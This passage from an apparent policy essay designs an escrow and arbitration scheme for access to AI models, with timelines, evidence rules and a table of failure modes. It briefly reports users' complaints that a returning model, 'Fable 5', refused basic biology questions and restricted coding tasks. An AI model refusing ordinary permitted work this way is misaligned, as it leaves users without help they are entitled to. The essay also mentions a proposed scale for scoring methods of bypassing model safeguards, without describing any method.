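Suppose the ministry's government files its claim on day 90. The chair makes the log order the next day and rules on hosting on day 95. By then the chair might be 97% sure of the shortfall, 55% sure that the government caused it and, if so, 80% sure that it had no legitimate reason. Multiplied together, these give a 43% chance that all three are true, so the chair refuses hosting for now. If wrongful hosting did only a third as much harm as wrongful refusal, 43% would be well above the threshold for hosting.

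The panel gets 30 days for this kind of claim instead of 14. Suppose the logs show that a rule redirected requests only from foreign government accounts. The three figures might then rise to 99%, 85% and 90%, or 76% when multiplied together, and hosting would start on day 120. The tribunal gets 90 days from the claim, so its award is due on day 180. Unless it finds stronger evidence of the government's role, it should extend hosting and keep the weights in escrow.

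Even if the tribunal ordered a transfer, the weights would arrive between day 185 and day 205. By then, a copy that was new when the trouble began would probably be no better than the best free model. However, the provider might still be making its regular deposits, since stopping them would undermine its claim that nothing was wrong, and the custodian would then have a newer copy to release.

The logs need protection from the first day of the agreement. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data when it launched Fable 5. If a developer deleted its records after 30 days, those from the first two months of this decline would be gone by the time the beneficiary filed. The custodian's daily sealed copies would prevent this loss.

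When Fable 5 returned in July, some users noticed a decline that was probably legitimate. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. A monitor would have detected that the older model was answering some requests. But Anthropic had announced the change, applied it to customers everywhere and said it would notify users when it blocked a request, so an escrow claim based on the new filter alone should fail. Anthropic also planned to charge subscribers extra for heavy use of Fable 5. A general price rise could breach a promise of a fixed daily volume at a fixed price, but it isn't a cutoff.

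### Failures to watch for

The procedure can fail even if everyone meets the deadlines. Five problems are likely enough to need their own clauses:

| Failure | Warning sign | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to appoint | The provider ignores a deadline or challenges every candidate | The PCA draws arbitrators by lot and its Secretary-General fills gaps within two days |
| Repeated short cutoffs | Service returns shortly before an award, then stops again | Days without service count towards a total over twelve months |
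| Withheld logs | A daily sealed copy is late or incomplete | After 48 hours, the decision-maker presumes that the missing logs support the beneficiary |
| Secret evidence | The provider cites security but shows nobody its file | A cleared expert reads the file, and the secret reason can delay release for at most 30 days |
| False claims | Independent probes still get answers during a supposed shutdown | The beneficiary pays the costs and loses early hosting after a second failed claim |

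If the parties can't form a tribunal, the Permanent Court of Arbitration rules let the Secretary-General appoint all the arbitrators and cancel any appointment already made. The technical panel needs a separate safeguard, and an engineering institute outside both states could choose its engineers. UNCITRAL suggests that a professional body could appoint adjudicators because it knows the specialists in its field.

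Short cutoffs could do a lot of damage without leading to a transfer. A provider that stopped service for 18 days every quarter would deny access for 72 days a year, yet each cutoff would end well before day 45. The agreement could let the tribunal order a transfer once cutoffs total more than 45 days in twelve months, even if service has resumed. In this example, the third cutoff would bring the total to 54 days.

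The total should cover every promised model. Otherwise a provider could restrict one company's model in June and another's in September without reaching the limit for either. The total should also count informal official requests as well as orders. Sobhan reported that while Anthropic's models were under restrictions, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

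The PCA's rule on missing evidence lets the tribunal decide on the evidence it has. This is too weak when the provider withholds its logs, because the provider holds most of the evidence. The presumption in the table gives the provider a reason to hand over the logs.

For secret evidence, UNCITRAL mentions limiting some information to "experts' eyes only". The expert would need an agreed way to report how serious a flaw is without describing it. Anthropic has proposed scoring methods of bypassing a model's safeguards on four points: how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone could use them, and how easily others could find them. A tribunal would learn far more from those scores than from the word "security". But Anthropic proposed the scale just after the government had restricted Anthropic's models, so both states should agree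 on any changes before they adopt it.

Bringing a false claim costs too little to deter a government. Stockholm's standard charge for an emergency case is €20,000, including the arbitrator's fee, plus legal costs, according to Lowther and Hummelmose. The Permanent Court of Arbitration rules allow a tribunal to demand security from the applicant and to make it pay for damage caused by an interim measure it should not have received. For hosted access, that could include the computing costs and the fees the developer would have earned. A beneficiary that loses an honest claim over an ambiguous safety fix should face no further penalty. One that fakes a shutdown, for example by blocking the service at its own border, should also lose the right to early hosting for a year.
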